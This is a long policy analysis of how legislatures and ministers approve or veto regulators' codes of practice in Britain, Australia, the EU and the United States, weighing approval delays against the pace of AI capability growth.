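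What counts as a rejection is also not always clear. In 1988 the Lords annulled two harbour orders at the government's request because the orders were technically defective (Hansard, 1995). In October 2015 the Lords approved cuts to tax credits subject to two conditions, and critics considered this decision effectively a rejection (Wheeler, 2015, *When Should the Lords Reject Secondary Legislation?*). Blackwell called it a decision to delay. By his count, the Commons had by then rejected 11 instruments since 1950 and the Lords seven, including two delays.

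The Lords' five outright refusals were in 1968, 2000 (twice), 2007 and 2012, according to UK Parliament's *Statutory Instruments* (2015) and the New Statesman. An outright refusal may not be final. After the Lords refused the 1968 order on sanctions against Southern Rhodesia, ministers presented it a second time and the Lords agreed to it (Hansard, 1984).

Peers still try to stop instruments but seem to have had no success recently. *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law tabled (House of Lords)*, a page in UK Parliament's online database, lists 16 motions to stop a draft instrument that needed the Lords' approval. Peers voted down nine of them. The database records no successful motions, but it does not include the older refusals.

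### Why members seldom vote a rule down

In the House of Commons, ministers control most of the timetable, so they can prevent a vote on a challenge to their own rules. Fox and Fowler (2021) examined the 2019–21 session in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*. Ministers laid more than 800 instruments in that session that were already law but that either House could cancel within 40 days. MPs tabled motions against 13 of them. The government found time to debate eight, but only three of those debates took place within the 40 days. The Commons last cancelled an instrument of this kind in 1979.

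Peers have more control over their time than MPs do, but they are unelected and usually avoid rejecting instruments. The Institute for Government also thought that they rarely use this power "precisely because it is so final". The two Houses can send a bill back and forth until they reach a compromise, but they cannot do this with an instrument.

The tax credits vote showed that using a veto can put it at risk. Within two months, the UK Government's *Strathclyde Review* (2015) set out options for reform, including removing the Lords from the procedure altogether and having peers go back to leaving their veto unused. The Lords kept the power, but peers who expect this reaction have a reason to save it for important matters.

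Kaeding and Stack gave two reasons for the low European figures. A veto takes a lot of work, because members have to understand a technical text, win over a committee and then assemble a large majority before the deadline. The Commission also dislikes public fights with the Parliament, so it tends to make concessions beforehand. If so, the veto mainly affects private negotiations. That is plausible, but they counted votes and did not measure concessions, and they ended by calling for research on how the institutions bargain.

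### What a threat can achieve

The evidence from Australia is better. Between 2001 and 2011, senators gave notice of 331 motions to disallow an instrument. They withdrew 217, lost 59 and won 27, according to the Australian Senate's figures.

Many withdrawn motions were never meant to reach a vote. A Senate committee checks every instrument and writes to the responsible minister or agency when it has a concern. If the committee still has no good answer as the deadline for a disallowance motion approaches, its chair gives notice of a motion. This preserves the Senate's power to disallow the instrument while the correspondence continues. The chair withdraws the motion once the committee is satisfied. Ministers have good reason to reply, because the Senate has never rejected a committee recommendation to disallow an instrument, and a motion left unresolved succeeds by default.

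The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation examined 1,500 instruments in 2024 and raised concerns about 348, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It gave nine protective notices and eventually withdrew all of them. Ministers and agencies gave the committee 93 undertakings, of which 85 were to improve an instrument's explanatory statement and only seven were to amend or revoke the instrument itself.

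In one case, a 2023 instrument allowed a computer program to decide when to demand information or documents about ships and aircraft for biosecurity reasons. The committee asked how officials would find and correct the program's mistakes. After several rounds of letters, the minister described the safeguards and agreed to add the description to the explanatory statement, and the committee closed the case. This gave people affected by the program a clearer account of it but did not change the rule.

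The committee reviews matters such as legality, clarity and consultation, but not policy. Its results are therefore good evidence that a veto can make officials explain themselves, but weak evidence that a veto can change how strict a safety rule is.

In Britain, Blackwell argued that the Lords' veto gives its scrutiny committees leverage and makes government departments more attentive. Between the May 2015 election and when he wrote, ministers withdrew 15 instruments and the Lords delayed two. But ministers withdraw instruments for many reasons, including drafting mistakes, so the 15 cannot all be counted as concessions.

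### A veto that nobody sees

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model in 1978 that explains how a veto can affect a decision even if no one uses it. In their model, one side, called the agenda setter, makes a proposal, and the other can only accept it or keep the existing arrangement.

A legislature's power to veto a regulator's code can change the code even if the veto is never used. In a simple example, strictness runs from 0 to 10 and the existing rule is at 2. The legislature prefers 5 and the regulator prefers 9. The legislature likes a rule less the further it is from 5 in either direction. The existing rule is three points too lenient for it, so it will accept anything up to 8, which is three points too strict. (It is indifferent between 8 and the existing rule, and is assumed to accept 8.) The regulator knows this, so it proposes 8 instead of 9, and the code passes without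 a veto.

The veto has still had an effect, because without it the regulator would have chosen 9. But only the regulator has gained from the new code, since 8 is as far from what the legislature wanted as the old rule was.

Now suppose new technology makes the existing rule almost useless. For example, the rule may require tests for chatbots that answer questions, when companies now sell agents that act on their own. If the old rule now counts as 0, it is five points from what the legislature wants, so the legislature would accept anything up to 10, including the regulator's preferred 9. The veto power then has no effect on the code, but the public record again contains a new code and no veto.

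A legislative veto is a weaker control over rules on a fast-moving technology, because the faster a code goes out of date, the more the legislature needs a new one and the harder it is to refuse it.

A minister who can direct changes has much more power. If the minister also wants 5, they can order the regulator to change the draft to 5. A minister who wanted 3 could get 3, because the legislature would accept it as closer to 5 than the old rule. The regulator may as well propose the minister's figure at the start, and then the minister has no need to issue a direction either.

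The model also shows why the choice between the negative and affirmative procedures matters. If the existing rule is again at 2, and organising a vote is as much trouble to the legislature as one point of strictness, the legislature will accept any code up to 9 under the negative procedure, because rejecting one requires a vote. Under the affirmative procedure, approval requires the vote, so it will approve a code only at 7 or below. A legislature with the same opinions therefore ends up with a code two points stricter under the negative procedure.

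### Where the model's assumptions fail

The regulator in the example knows what the legislature will accept, but a real regulator has to guess. If the legislature prefers 4, it will accept nothing above 6, and a proposal of 8 will fail. Some vetoes probably happen because the regulator guessed wrong in this way. A regulator that is unsure may propose 6 to be safe, which gives the legislature more influence than the basic model predicts.

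The model also treats the legislature as one person. In Britain either House can reject a code, so if the Commons prefers 5 and the Lords prefer 4, the regulator can again go no higher than 6. A single scale also cannot capture every disagreement. Members may agree with a code's strictness on child safety but object that its age checks collect too much personal data.

Another assumption is that the regulator makes one final offer, but Ofcom must write another draft if either House rejects its code. A House may reject a draft at 8 if it expects the next one to be at 6 and can tolerate the old rule while it waits. The regulator may also be more willing to compromise because it will need the same members' goodwill for later codes.

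Real powers of direction are narrower than the one in the example. Under section 44 of the Online Safety Act, a minister can direct Ofcom only for one of a short list of reasons and cannot order it to include a particular measure. A legislature that can rewrite a rule, as New Zealand's can, does better than the model predicts because it can replace 8 with 5.

The example has a regulator that wants stricter rules than the legislature does. The opposite happened with Ofcom's codes for protecting children.

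### The children's codes

Ofcom submitted its final draft codes on protecting children to the minister on 24 April 2025, and they took effect on 25 July, according to Hansard's *Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2025). Lord Clement-Jones tabled his motion of regret in May, while Parliament could still reject the drafts. The Lords debated it on 30 October, more than three months after the codes took effect.

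Most of the speakers thought the codes were too weak. Clement-Jones complained that Ofcom only required platforms to reduce how often they showed children some harmful material, such as dangerous stunts, when it could have told them to stop recommending it. He also said some companies had persuaded Ofcom that moderating certain content was not technically feasible, so Ofcom had settled for alternatives such as blocking access to group chats where the content had appeared. Another peer said platforms had little reason to treat 13-year-olds differently from 17-year-olds, because the codes gave little detail on this and companies that followed them were safe from enforcement.

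Rejecting the codes would not have helped these peers. The main duties to protect children began only when the first codes did, so children would have had less protection until Ofcom had consulted again and produced another draft. On the strictness scale, the peers might have wanted 8 and Ofcom 5, but rejection would have meant something close to 0. The peers therefore had to accept 5, and Ofcom did not have to compromise.

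A motion of regret avoids this problem, but it has no legal effect, even if the House passes it. On 4 November 2026, for example, the Lords passed one against new sanctions regulations by 94 votes to 90, and the regulations stayed in force, as Globes' *Sanctions against Israel* (2026) reported.

Letting a weak code through can also make it harder to get stronger rules elsewhere. Baroness Barran told the Lords that she and others had proposed raising the minimum age for social media and stopping children from using virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location from age checks. The Department for Education had cited the coming codes as one reason to wait. Lord Russell wanted a committee of both Houses to question Ofcom regularly about how it was carrying out the Act. The minister replied that this was a matter for the House.

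Ministers do not seem to have used their power to direct Ofcom under section 44, although no official statement confirms this either way. They are very unlikely to have issued a direction on the children's codes. One peer said in the debate that the drafts had been before Parliament since April, so the minister must have had them for less than a week. Both Houses would also have had to vote to approve any changes a minister had ordered, and the minister who replied to the debate described no such vote.

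Nobody appears to have reported a direction on Ofcom's other codes. This is the main evidence that none was given, and it has some weight because the Act normally requires the minister to publish a direction, or at least a notice that a secret one exists. But ministers may still have influenced the codes, since Ofcom must consult them and may have written its drafts with their likely objections in mind.

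### The equality code

A minister obtained changes to a draft code from Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, without ever refusing to approve it. The code explains how shops, hospitals, clubs and other organisations can comply with the Equality Act 2010. The Commission was already revising the 2011 version when the Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that "sex" in the Act means biological sex. The ruling made the passages on single-sex services the most contested part of the new code.

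The Commission sent its draft to the minister for approval on 4 September 2025. The government was still considering it five months later. It then sent back what the Commission's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, called "a narrow set of comments", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog sends amended draft services Code of Practice*. The Commission submitted an amended draft in April 2026. The minister, Bridget Phillipson, approved it and laid it before Parliament on 21 May, as she announced in *Equality Act 2010* (2026). Neither House voted against it within the 40 days, according to the Scottish Government's *Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2026), and it took effect on 5 August.

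The effect of the government's comments is much harder to establish. Stephenson said that the Commission had made adjustments where they helped the code give accurate and practical guidance. She attributed them to the government's feedback, the consultation responses and further legal analysis, and Phillipson gave a similar account. Neither listed the changes or said which ones the government had asked for. Someone with both drafts could see which wording had changed, but not whether a minister, a charity or a lawyer had prompted the change.

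The comments may have been as narrow as Stephenson said, and may have corrected real legal errors. The Commission may also have accepted changes it did not much like because the alternative was to leave organisations with a code from 2011 that no longer matched the law. The longer the minister waits, the more pressure the regulator is under to agree, at least if it worries more about the outdated code than the minister does.

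If Phillipson had rejected the draft, she would have had to give the Commission written reasons. Instead, she sent comments and waited for a new version. The law doesn't require reasons for an informal request like this. Formal refusals are rare, and such requests make them unnecessary.

Parliament's role was also awkwardly timed. The government needed a separate order to revoke the 2011 code. It made the order on 14 July and brought it into force on 5 August, but either House could object until 25 October, according to UK Parliament's *Equality Act 2010 (Code of Practice on Services, Public Functions and Associations)* (2026). Members could therefore have voted on whether to keep the old code more than two months after organisations had switched to the new one.

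### What a low count can show

Neither the equality code nor the children's codes were formally refused. The regulator changed its draft of the equality code after hearing from a minister who could block it, while the peers who were unhappy with the children's codes had no useful way to block them. Another code might get through simply because everybody liked it. The number of vetoes would be zero in all three cases, so it cannot show whether a power is idle or working.

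A low number of vetoes may mean only that the government controls the legislature. The Australian government had a Senate majority from July 2005 until it lost the election of November 2007, and the Senate disallowed no instruments in 2006 or 2007. In 2009, when a different government had no majority there, the Senate disallowed seven. The quality of ministers' rules is unlikely to have fallen enough in two years to explain the difference.

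Senators still gave notice of 52 motions in 2006, when the government controlled the Senate, and withdrew 32 of them. If many of those were protective notices, as is usual, the committee was still getting answers from ministers. Its influence probably depended less on the chance of defeat than on the default rule, which forced the government to deal with each motion, and on the committee's reputation for leaving policy alone.

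The most direct test would be to compare the draft a regulator first submits with the version that takes effect, and find out who asked for each change. That is possible only if the regulator publishes its original draft and the minister publishes any comments. The abandoned clause 35 of the British data protection bill would have required the minister to publish comments on the Information Commissioner's codes. Without such a rule, the public record will usually look the same whether or not a minister asked for changes in private.

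## How long approval takes, set against the pace of AI

The need for approval can delay a code even if nobody blocks it, because the code has to wait while a minister or legislature decides whether to object. In most recent cases, though, the regulator spent much longer drafting the code and consulting on it.

### Ofcom's first codes

The codes on illegal content were the first that Ofcom wrote under the Online Safety Act.

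| Date | Step | Days since the Act passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 October 2023 | The Act receives Royal Assent | 0 |
| 9 November 2023 | Ofcom opens its main consultation | 14 |
| 23 February 2024 | The main consultation closes | 120 |
| 8 May 2024 | Ofcom consults on protecting children and includes some changed proposals on illegal content | 195 |
| 2 August 2024 | Ofcom consults on content showing torture and animal cruelty | 281 |
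| 16 December 2024 | Ofcom publishes its decision and the minister lays the drafts before Parliament | 417 |
| 17 March 2025 | The codes take effect | 508 |

DSIT's *Online Safety Act* (2024), the memorandum sent to Parliament with the drafts, gives the opening dates of the consultations. HSF Kramer's *Ofcom publishes Illegal Harms Codes of Practice* gives the closing date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ofcom illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* gives the date the codes took effect.

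Drafting and consultation took 417 of the 508 days, or 82%. Ofcom had to cover more than 130 priority offences and over 100,000 services, according to its *Statement* (2024). It received 353 responses to the three consultations and published more than 1,000 pages of reasoning. It still finished four months before the Act's 18-month deadline.

The minister caused almost no delay. He laid the drafts before Parliament on the day Ofcom published its decision (Kyle, 2024), and DSIT stated that he did not intend to direct any changes. DSIT has therefore confirmed that, for these codes at least, he did not use his power of direction.

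Parliament's stage took longer than 40 days. A code takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it, so Ofcom must have issued these on about 24 February, ten weeks after the minister laid them. The Christmas recess probably explains much of the difference. But the wait harmed users less than it seems to have done, because platforms had until 16 March to assess the risks on their services, and many of the codes' measures depended on the results. The minister expected the risk assessments and Parliament's stage to finish together. Even if Parliament had approved the codes in a day, many platforms would probably not have been ready to follow them.

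### Later amendments

In June 2025 Ofcom consulted on a large package of extra measures. One was to use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, to stop people reposting intimate images without consent. In February 2026 the Prime Minister promised rapid action on such images, and Ofcom took the measure out of the package to decide on it early, according to DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*. Ofcom published its decision on 18 May, more than ten months after the consultation opened.

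The minister laid the draft on 1 June. On 9 September, 100 days later, Ofcom (2026) was still warning firms that they had only weeks to prepare. The summer recess presumably paused the 40-day count. By late November Ofcom (2026) had opened two investigations into companies it suspected of breaking the new rules.

Splitting the package still got the intimate-image measure to Parliament five and a half months before most of the other measures, without the minister or Parliament giving up any power over it. Those other measures reached Parliament on 16 November, when Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, announced amendments to four codes and one new code. They should take effect from early 2027, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*.

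Ofcom also proposed measures for public emergencies, including a dedicated channel between platforms and the police. DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* traces them to the disorder that followed the Southport murders in the summer of 2024. Ofcom submitted the draft to the minister on 12 June 2026, according to DSIT's *Draft amendments (No.2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026). That was almost two years after the disorder, and nobody outside Ofcom had yet had a chance to block the draft.

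Parliament's stage is harder to justify for small updates. In December 2025 the government made cyberflashing (sending someone unwanted sexual images) and encouraging serious self-harm priority offences, which platforms must act against. In March 2026 Ofcom consulted on changes to its codes that were mainly administrative, according to Computer Weekly's *Self-harm and cyberflashing added to online safety offences list* (2026). Parliament still had to consider them, so they were not due to take effect until the autumn. The shortcut for minor amendments would have been quicker, but it skips both Parliament and consultation, and Microsoft used the consultation to warn that a separate category for cyberflashing might duplicate work.

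### Four codes compared

| Code | Drafting and consultation | Approval and entry into force | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom's first illegal content codes | 417 days | 91 days | 508 days |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | 343 days | 22 days | 365 days |
| British equality code | At least 4 months | 335 days | At least 15 months |
| ICO's code on AI | Nearly 7 months so far | At least 61 days, still to come | Expected in 2027 |

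The count for the EU code runs from 1 August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, to the Commission's opinion that the code was adequate. The drafters finished ten weeks after the Act's target date of 2 May 2025. The Commission then took 22 days to judge the code adequate. It could move quickly because its own AI Office had organised the drafting, so the short wait partly reflects how little outside approval the code needed.

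Of the four codes, only the equality code spent most of its known time on approval. The minister laid it before Parliament 259 days after the regulator submitted the draft, although the regulator spent some of those days revising the text after the government commented. One code is thin evidence, but it suggests that an open-ended ministerial stage is more likely to delay a code than a parliamentary stage with a deadline. A code can also be slow without needing a minister's approval. No minister has to approve the ICO's AI code, which ministers formally required in May 2026, but lawyers do not expect it before 2027.

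### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the estimated time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when Ofcom's first codes took effect. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

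At that rate, a delay of *m* months multiplies the time horizon by 2^(*m*/3.6).

| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission's opinion on the EU code | 22 days | 1.15 times |
| Shortest British parliamentary procedure | 61 days | 1.5 times |
| Parliamentary stage of Ofcom's first codes | 91 days | 1.8 times |
| Approval of the equality code | 11 months | 8 times |
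| Drafting of the EU code | 343 days | 9 times |
| Drafting of Ofcom's first codes | 417 days | 14 times |

Suppose the best model can complete two-hour tasks when a regulator finishes its draft. The best model would complete three-hour tasks by the end of the shortest British procedure, and tasks of more than 16 hours after a wait as long as the equality code's.

The table applies the current rate to delays that mostly happened when progress was slower. In January, METR (2026) published a note by one of its researchers that put the long-run trend at one doubling every six or seven months. At that rate, growth over 11 months would be a little over threefold.

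The current rate seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% change would put the growth over 11 months between seven and ten and a half times. The time horizons of individual models are much less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if there is a systematic error in the human times.

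How much this matters depends on what the code contains. Suppose that, for the hacking test in the invented code, the regulator chooses exercises that take an expert up to four hours, when the best models can manage exercises that take an expert two hours. If hacking ability grew at METR's rate, the best models would pass nearly all the exercises 11 months later, and the results would no longer show which model was the most dangerous. The requirement to test would still make sense, but the regulator would need new exercises.

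METR has had this problem with its own tests. It started with about 170 tasks, and within a year it was running short of tasks longer than two hours. The November update added much longer ones. A statutory code that listed the original tasks would have begun to fail in less time than Ofcom took to write its first codes.

METR's doubling time is a poor guide for most other parts of a code. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The January note reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Models also lag on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on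 Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

An eightfold increase in time horizon does not make a model eight times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A model that succeeds half the time may also be too unreliable for work in which mistakes have serious consequences. This unreliability may limit attackers less than businesses, since an attacker who can try again needs only one success.

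Progress on real work may be slower than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks that take two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from company data like these that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. Even so, the success rate on OpenAI's tasks doubled in seven months, less than half the 17 months it can take to write a code.

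Ofcom's codes are going out of date for a different reason. Hash matching recognises only images already in a database, but generative AI can produce new ones. The November 2026 package therefore recommends that some platforms use tools that can detect previously unidentified child abuse images. Kyle said on the day he laid the first codes that Ofcom would consult on wider automated detection. The new measures will apply more than two years after that day, and Ofcom will have spent most of that time drafting and consulting.

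### Europe's late standards

Technical work can delay a law long after politicians have passed it. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the harmonised standards meant to help companies comply were late.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties. The amending regulation says that late standards and delays in setting up national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for job screening and similar uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, also attributes the extension partly to the problems with standards.

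The Parliament adopted its position on the postponement on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, about a month before the duties would have begun. Although nobody had vetoed a standard, they changed the law before the technical experts had finished explaining how to comply with it.

Some systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer than 16 months. According to Orrick, if a job-screening system is on the EU market before December 2027, the requirements will apply only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. A private employer could keep using such a system for years without the duties ever applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

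### Ways to speed up a code

One remedy is to put principles in the code and detail in guidance, which the regulator can revise without outside approval. Ofcom did this with part of its hash-matching measure. Some databases contain images that nobody has checked, so a match may be a mistake. Ofcom published separate draft guidance, which the Act did not require, on what proportion of matches people should review. It can update this advice quickly if the technology improves. But if the code asks for an appropriate amount of review and the guidance explains what is appropriate, Ofcom can change what earns deemed compliance without a vote. If Ofcom sent any such change to a parliamentary committee when publishing it, members could object without delaying the change.

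Scheduled reviews weaken accountability less. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of banned AI practices needs changing. Section 47 of the Online Safety Act (*Codes of practice about duties*) requires Ofcom to keep its codes under review but sets no timetable. A fixed date makes neglect easier to spot, especially if the regulator has to publish its conclusions. But the regulator will usually be reviewing its own work, and it may put off an urgent change because a review is coming. A review also doesn't shorten the amendment process that follows, so checking a code every six months would achieve little if each change then took 17 months.

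Urgent rules can take effect before legislators vote on them. Under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, British ministers can make emergency regulations that apply at once but lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them. Long recesses do not count towards the 28 days. Ministers made England's first Covid lockdown regulations on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not vote on them until 4 May. By then people had lived under the rules for more than five weeks, which a vote against them could not have undone. An urgent safety code would be less drastic, but it would have to protect firms that followed it in good faith if Parliament later rejected it. Otherwise cautious firms would wait for the vote before complying, which would defeat the purpose of the urgent procedure.

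An expiry date forces the supporters of a rule to defend it again. Australia's Legislation Act 2003 automatically repeals most legislative instruments about ten years after their registration, unless the government acts to keep them. That is much too long for a test of frontier models, whose time horizons are doubling in less than four months at METR's current rate. New Zealand's temporary privacy codes, which last up to a year, are a better example to follow.

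Expiry dates seem to strengthen accountability, but they also let opponents end a code by doing nothing. If a code expires while its replacement is awaiting a minister's approval, firms are left without one. Frequent renewals can also become so routine that few legislators read the text. A legislature could avoid a gap between codes by letting the old one continue for a few months while it considers the new one.

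The fastest remedy is to let a regulator change a threshold on its own. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can do this with the countercyclical capital buffer, a reserve that banks build up in good times so that they can keep lending in bad ones. On 11 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the committee cut the UK rate from 1% to zero with immediate effect, without needing approval from ministers or Parliament.

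Ofcom has less freedom over the size at which a platform takes on extra duties under the Online Safety Act. It published its advice in March 2024. The minister accepted its recommendations but did not lay the regulations before Parliament until December, after an election and a change of government. Letting Ofcom decide would have saved up to nine months.

However, the choice was partly political. Critics wanted the strictest category to include especially dangerous small sites, but Kyle chose thresholds based on large numbers of users, such as 34 million a month for some platforms. A regulator that settled such a dispute alone would be deciding who the law was mainly for. Parliament could keep that decision and still allow quick adjustments by setting a range. A frontier AI law might, for example, let the regulator move a computing threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 operations but require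 a vote to go outside those limits.

### When delay is useful

Speed also has risks, and some of the time Ofcom spent on its codes improved them. Respondents to its consultation pointed out that unchecked databases could lead platforms to block lawful pictures. Ofcom also dropped some planned rules on children's livestreaming from the November package, because the government intended to ban under-16s from social media. Waiting spared platforms the cost of safeguards they might soon not have needed, although critics said Ofcom should have used every tool it had.

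These are good reasons to allow time for consultation, but much weaker reasons for a long wait afterwards, when there may be nobody examining the text. Parliament learns little about a code during a recess. There is no public evidence that the government's comments on the equality code needed eight and a half months.

The value of waiting also depends on which mistake would be harder to reverse. If a code requires a pointless safety test, developers lose time and money until the regulator withdraws the requirement. But if a developer releases a downloadable model that helps people make biological weapons, no later code can get the copies back. For such a danger, a short urgent code that expires within a year is better than a thorough code that arrives a year late, as long as the regulator writes the thorough one in the meantime.

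## What the United States constitution allows Congress to keep

Either House of the British Parliament can stop one of Ofcom's codes with a single vote, but the United States Congress can stop a federal regulator's rule only if the President signs the measure or two-thirds of each house vote to override the President's veto. The Supreme Court settled this in 1983, after Congress had been giving itself vetoes in its laws for half a century. Any federal AI law that leaves the detail to a regulator, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, must comply with that ruling.

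### Fifty years of legislative vetoes

President Herbert Hoover suggested the legislative veto, offering it to Congress in exchange for broad authority to reorganise the federal government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). The resulting law of 1932 let either house reject his plans. Later presidents often accepted similar terms when they wanted new powers, including over the economy in wartime. By 1975 Congress had put 295 such provisions into 196 statutes, according to a count that Chief Justice Burger quoted in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

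Congress used some of these vetoes much more than other legislatures have used theirs. Presidents submitted 115 reorganisation plans, and Congress rejected 23, or one in five. Much of the difference from the British Parliament is probably because these plans were few and important, while Parliament handles thousands of routine instruments.

### A student's deportation

Jagdish Rai Chadha was born in Kenya, held a British passport and came to the United States in 1966 as a student. He stayed after his visa expired in 1972. Two years later an immigration judge suspended his deportation, partly because it would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either house of Congress overrule such a decision. In December 1975, three days before the deadline to act, the House of Representatives passed a resolution overruling six of the 340 suspensions it had reviewed, including Chadha's. Members had no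 printed copy of the resolution, and there was no debate or recorded vote.

Under the Constitution, Congress can make law only if both houses pass the same measure (bicameralism) and send it to the President to sign or veto (presentment). The Court therefore had to decide whether the House had made law when it voted against Chadha. Burger and five other justices held that it had, because the vote changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, including Chadha, who could otherwise have stayed in the country. The Constitution lists a few things that one house can do alone, such as the Senate's approval of treaties, and this was not one of them. Burger was willing to assume that the legislative veto was useful, but said this could not make it constitutional.

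Justice Powell agreed that Chadha should win but wanted a narrower ruling. He thought the House had acted like a court by deciding whether six particular people met the legal test for staying. That reasoning would have left open whether Congress could veto general rules, such as a regulator's code.

Justice White dissented, arguing that without the veto Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing its power to unelected officials. Agencies already made rules with the force of law, although neither house voted on them and the President didn't sign them. If Congress could give that power away, White saw no reason why it could not keep a check on it. He also pointed out that the Court had upheld laws letting farmers veto restrictions on their own markets, yet it would not let Congress keep a veto for itself.

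White's argument is more persuasive for codes than for deportations, because a code that a legislature rejects in draft has never changed anybody's rights, whereas Chadha had won permission to stay and then lost it. The majority answered that once Congress has delegated a decision, it must accept the result until it passes a new law.

### The used-car rule

Two weeks later the Court confirmed that *Chadha* also applied to general rules and to votes by both houses. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent regulator that protects consumers. In August 1981, after more than five years of work, the FTC announced a rule requiring used-car dealers to display a window sticker giving details of the warranty and any defects they knew about.

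Under a 1980 law, an FTC rule could not take effect if both houses voted against it within 90 days of continuous session. Dealers lobbied hard against the FTC's used car rule, and the Senate rejected it on 18 May 1982, followed by the House on 26 May. In her statement *Congressional Veto of FTC Used Car Rule*, FTC commissioner Bailey (1982) said that Congress had never before voted to overturn an FTC rule in the agency's 68 years.

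Two consumer groups sued, and the full federal appeals court in Washington found the veto unconstitutional in *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. On 6 July 1983 the Supreme Court upheld that decision without an opinion. This case is a closer precedent for an AI code than *Chadha* because both houses had voted for the veto, and an independent regulator had written the rule, which applied to a whole industry. The veto was still unconstitutional because Congress had not presented it to the President.

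White (1983) dissented again in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council*. He thought the majority's reasoning had a "particularly hollow ring" for independent regulators. He argued that the veto could not take power from the President, who had no day-to-day control over their rules. Without the veto, he warned, these agencies would become a fourth branch of government that neither Congress nor the President directly controlled.

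The ruling revived the used-car rule, as Mulock (1983) explained in *The FTC's Used Car Rule*, but the FTC then reconsidered the rule and dropped the duty to disclose known defects. Consumers Union challenged the weaker version and lost in an opinion by Judge Scalia, then on the appeals court. The FTC had new leadership by that time, so it is hard to tell how much the failed veto contributed to the change.

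GAO, Congress's audit office, found only one clear change in how the FTC made rules while Congress could veto them, which was the extra step of sending them to Congress. Commissioners and staff thought congressional review might have affected their decisions in only one instance. However, the FTC had submitted just two rules, so its staff had little experience of the veto.

### Attempts to get round the ruling

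In 1986 Congress transferred Washington's two main airports from the federal government to a new regional authority. Congress also set up a review board of nine of its members, which could veto the authority's decisions. The law described the board's members as serving "in their individual capacities", as representatives of the airports' users. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that the board was still an unconstitutional way for Congress to keep control.

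Congress then replaced the board's veto with a power to make recommendations. If the airport authority rejected one, it had to report its reasons to Congress and wait 60 days before going ahead. The leaders of the two houses provided lists of candidates for the board. Its members no longer had to belong to Congress, though eight of the nine did. An appeals court held that this board was also unconstitutional, because it still acted for Congress and could force the authority to delay a decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Congress abolished the board in 1996.

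A congressional body can delay an agency's action somewhat if it has little discretion over the delay. When a company complains to GAO that a federal agency awarded a contract unfairly, the agency must usually stop work on the contract while GAO investigates. Two appeals courts upheld this arrangement. An outside company starts the process, the law limits its length, and the agency can reject GAO's recommendation and, in urgent cases, go ahead before GAO decides. A congressional office that reviewed AI codes would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if it copied these features, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on such a pause.

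When a law has included an invalid veto, courts have generally removed the veto and left the rest of the law in place. The regulator then keeps its power to make rules, without the check Congress wanted. Congress can prevent this by stating in the law that the regulator's power ends if a court strikes down the veto.

Congress kept writing legislative vetoes into law after the *Chadha* decision, adding nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013. Many give a say to the committees that control agencies' funding. Courts are unlikely to enforce these provisions, but an agency that needs money next year may choose to comply.

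### What Congress can still do

Congress can require a regulator to report a draft code and then wait before putting it into effect. The Court mentioned such "report-and-wait" rules with approval in *Chadha*. Members can use the time to question the regulator, publicise their objections or pass a law. A fixed wait of 60 days seems constitutional. It is less clear whether a law can let Congress extend the wait by its own vote, because that vote would affect people outside Congress without the President's agreement.

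A waiting period achieves little if Congress cannot act before it ends, so some laws add a fast-track procedure that limits debate, restricts amendments and stops a committee from holding up a proposal indefinitely. The proposal is usually a joint resolution, which satisfies *Chadha* because it goes to the President like a bill.

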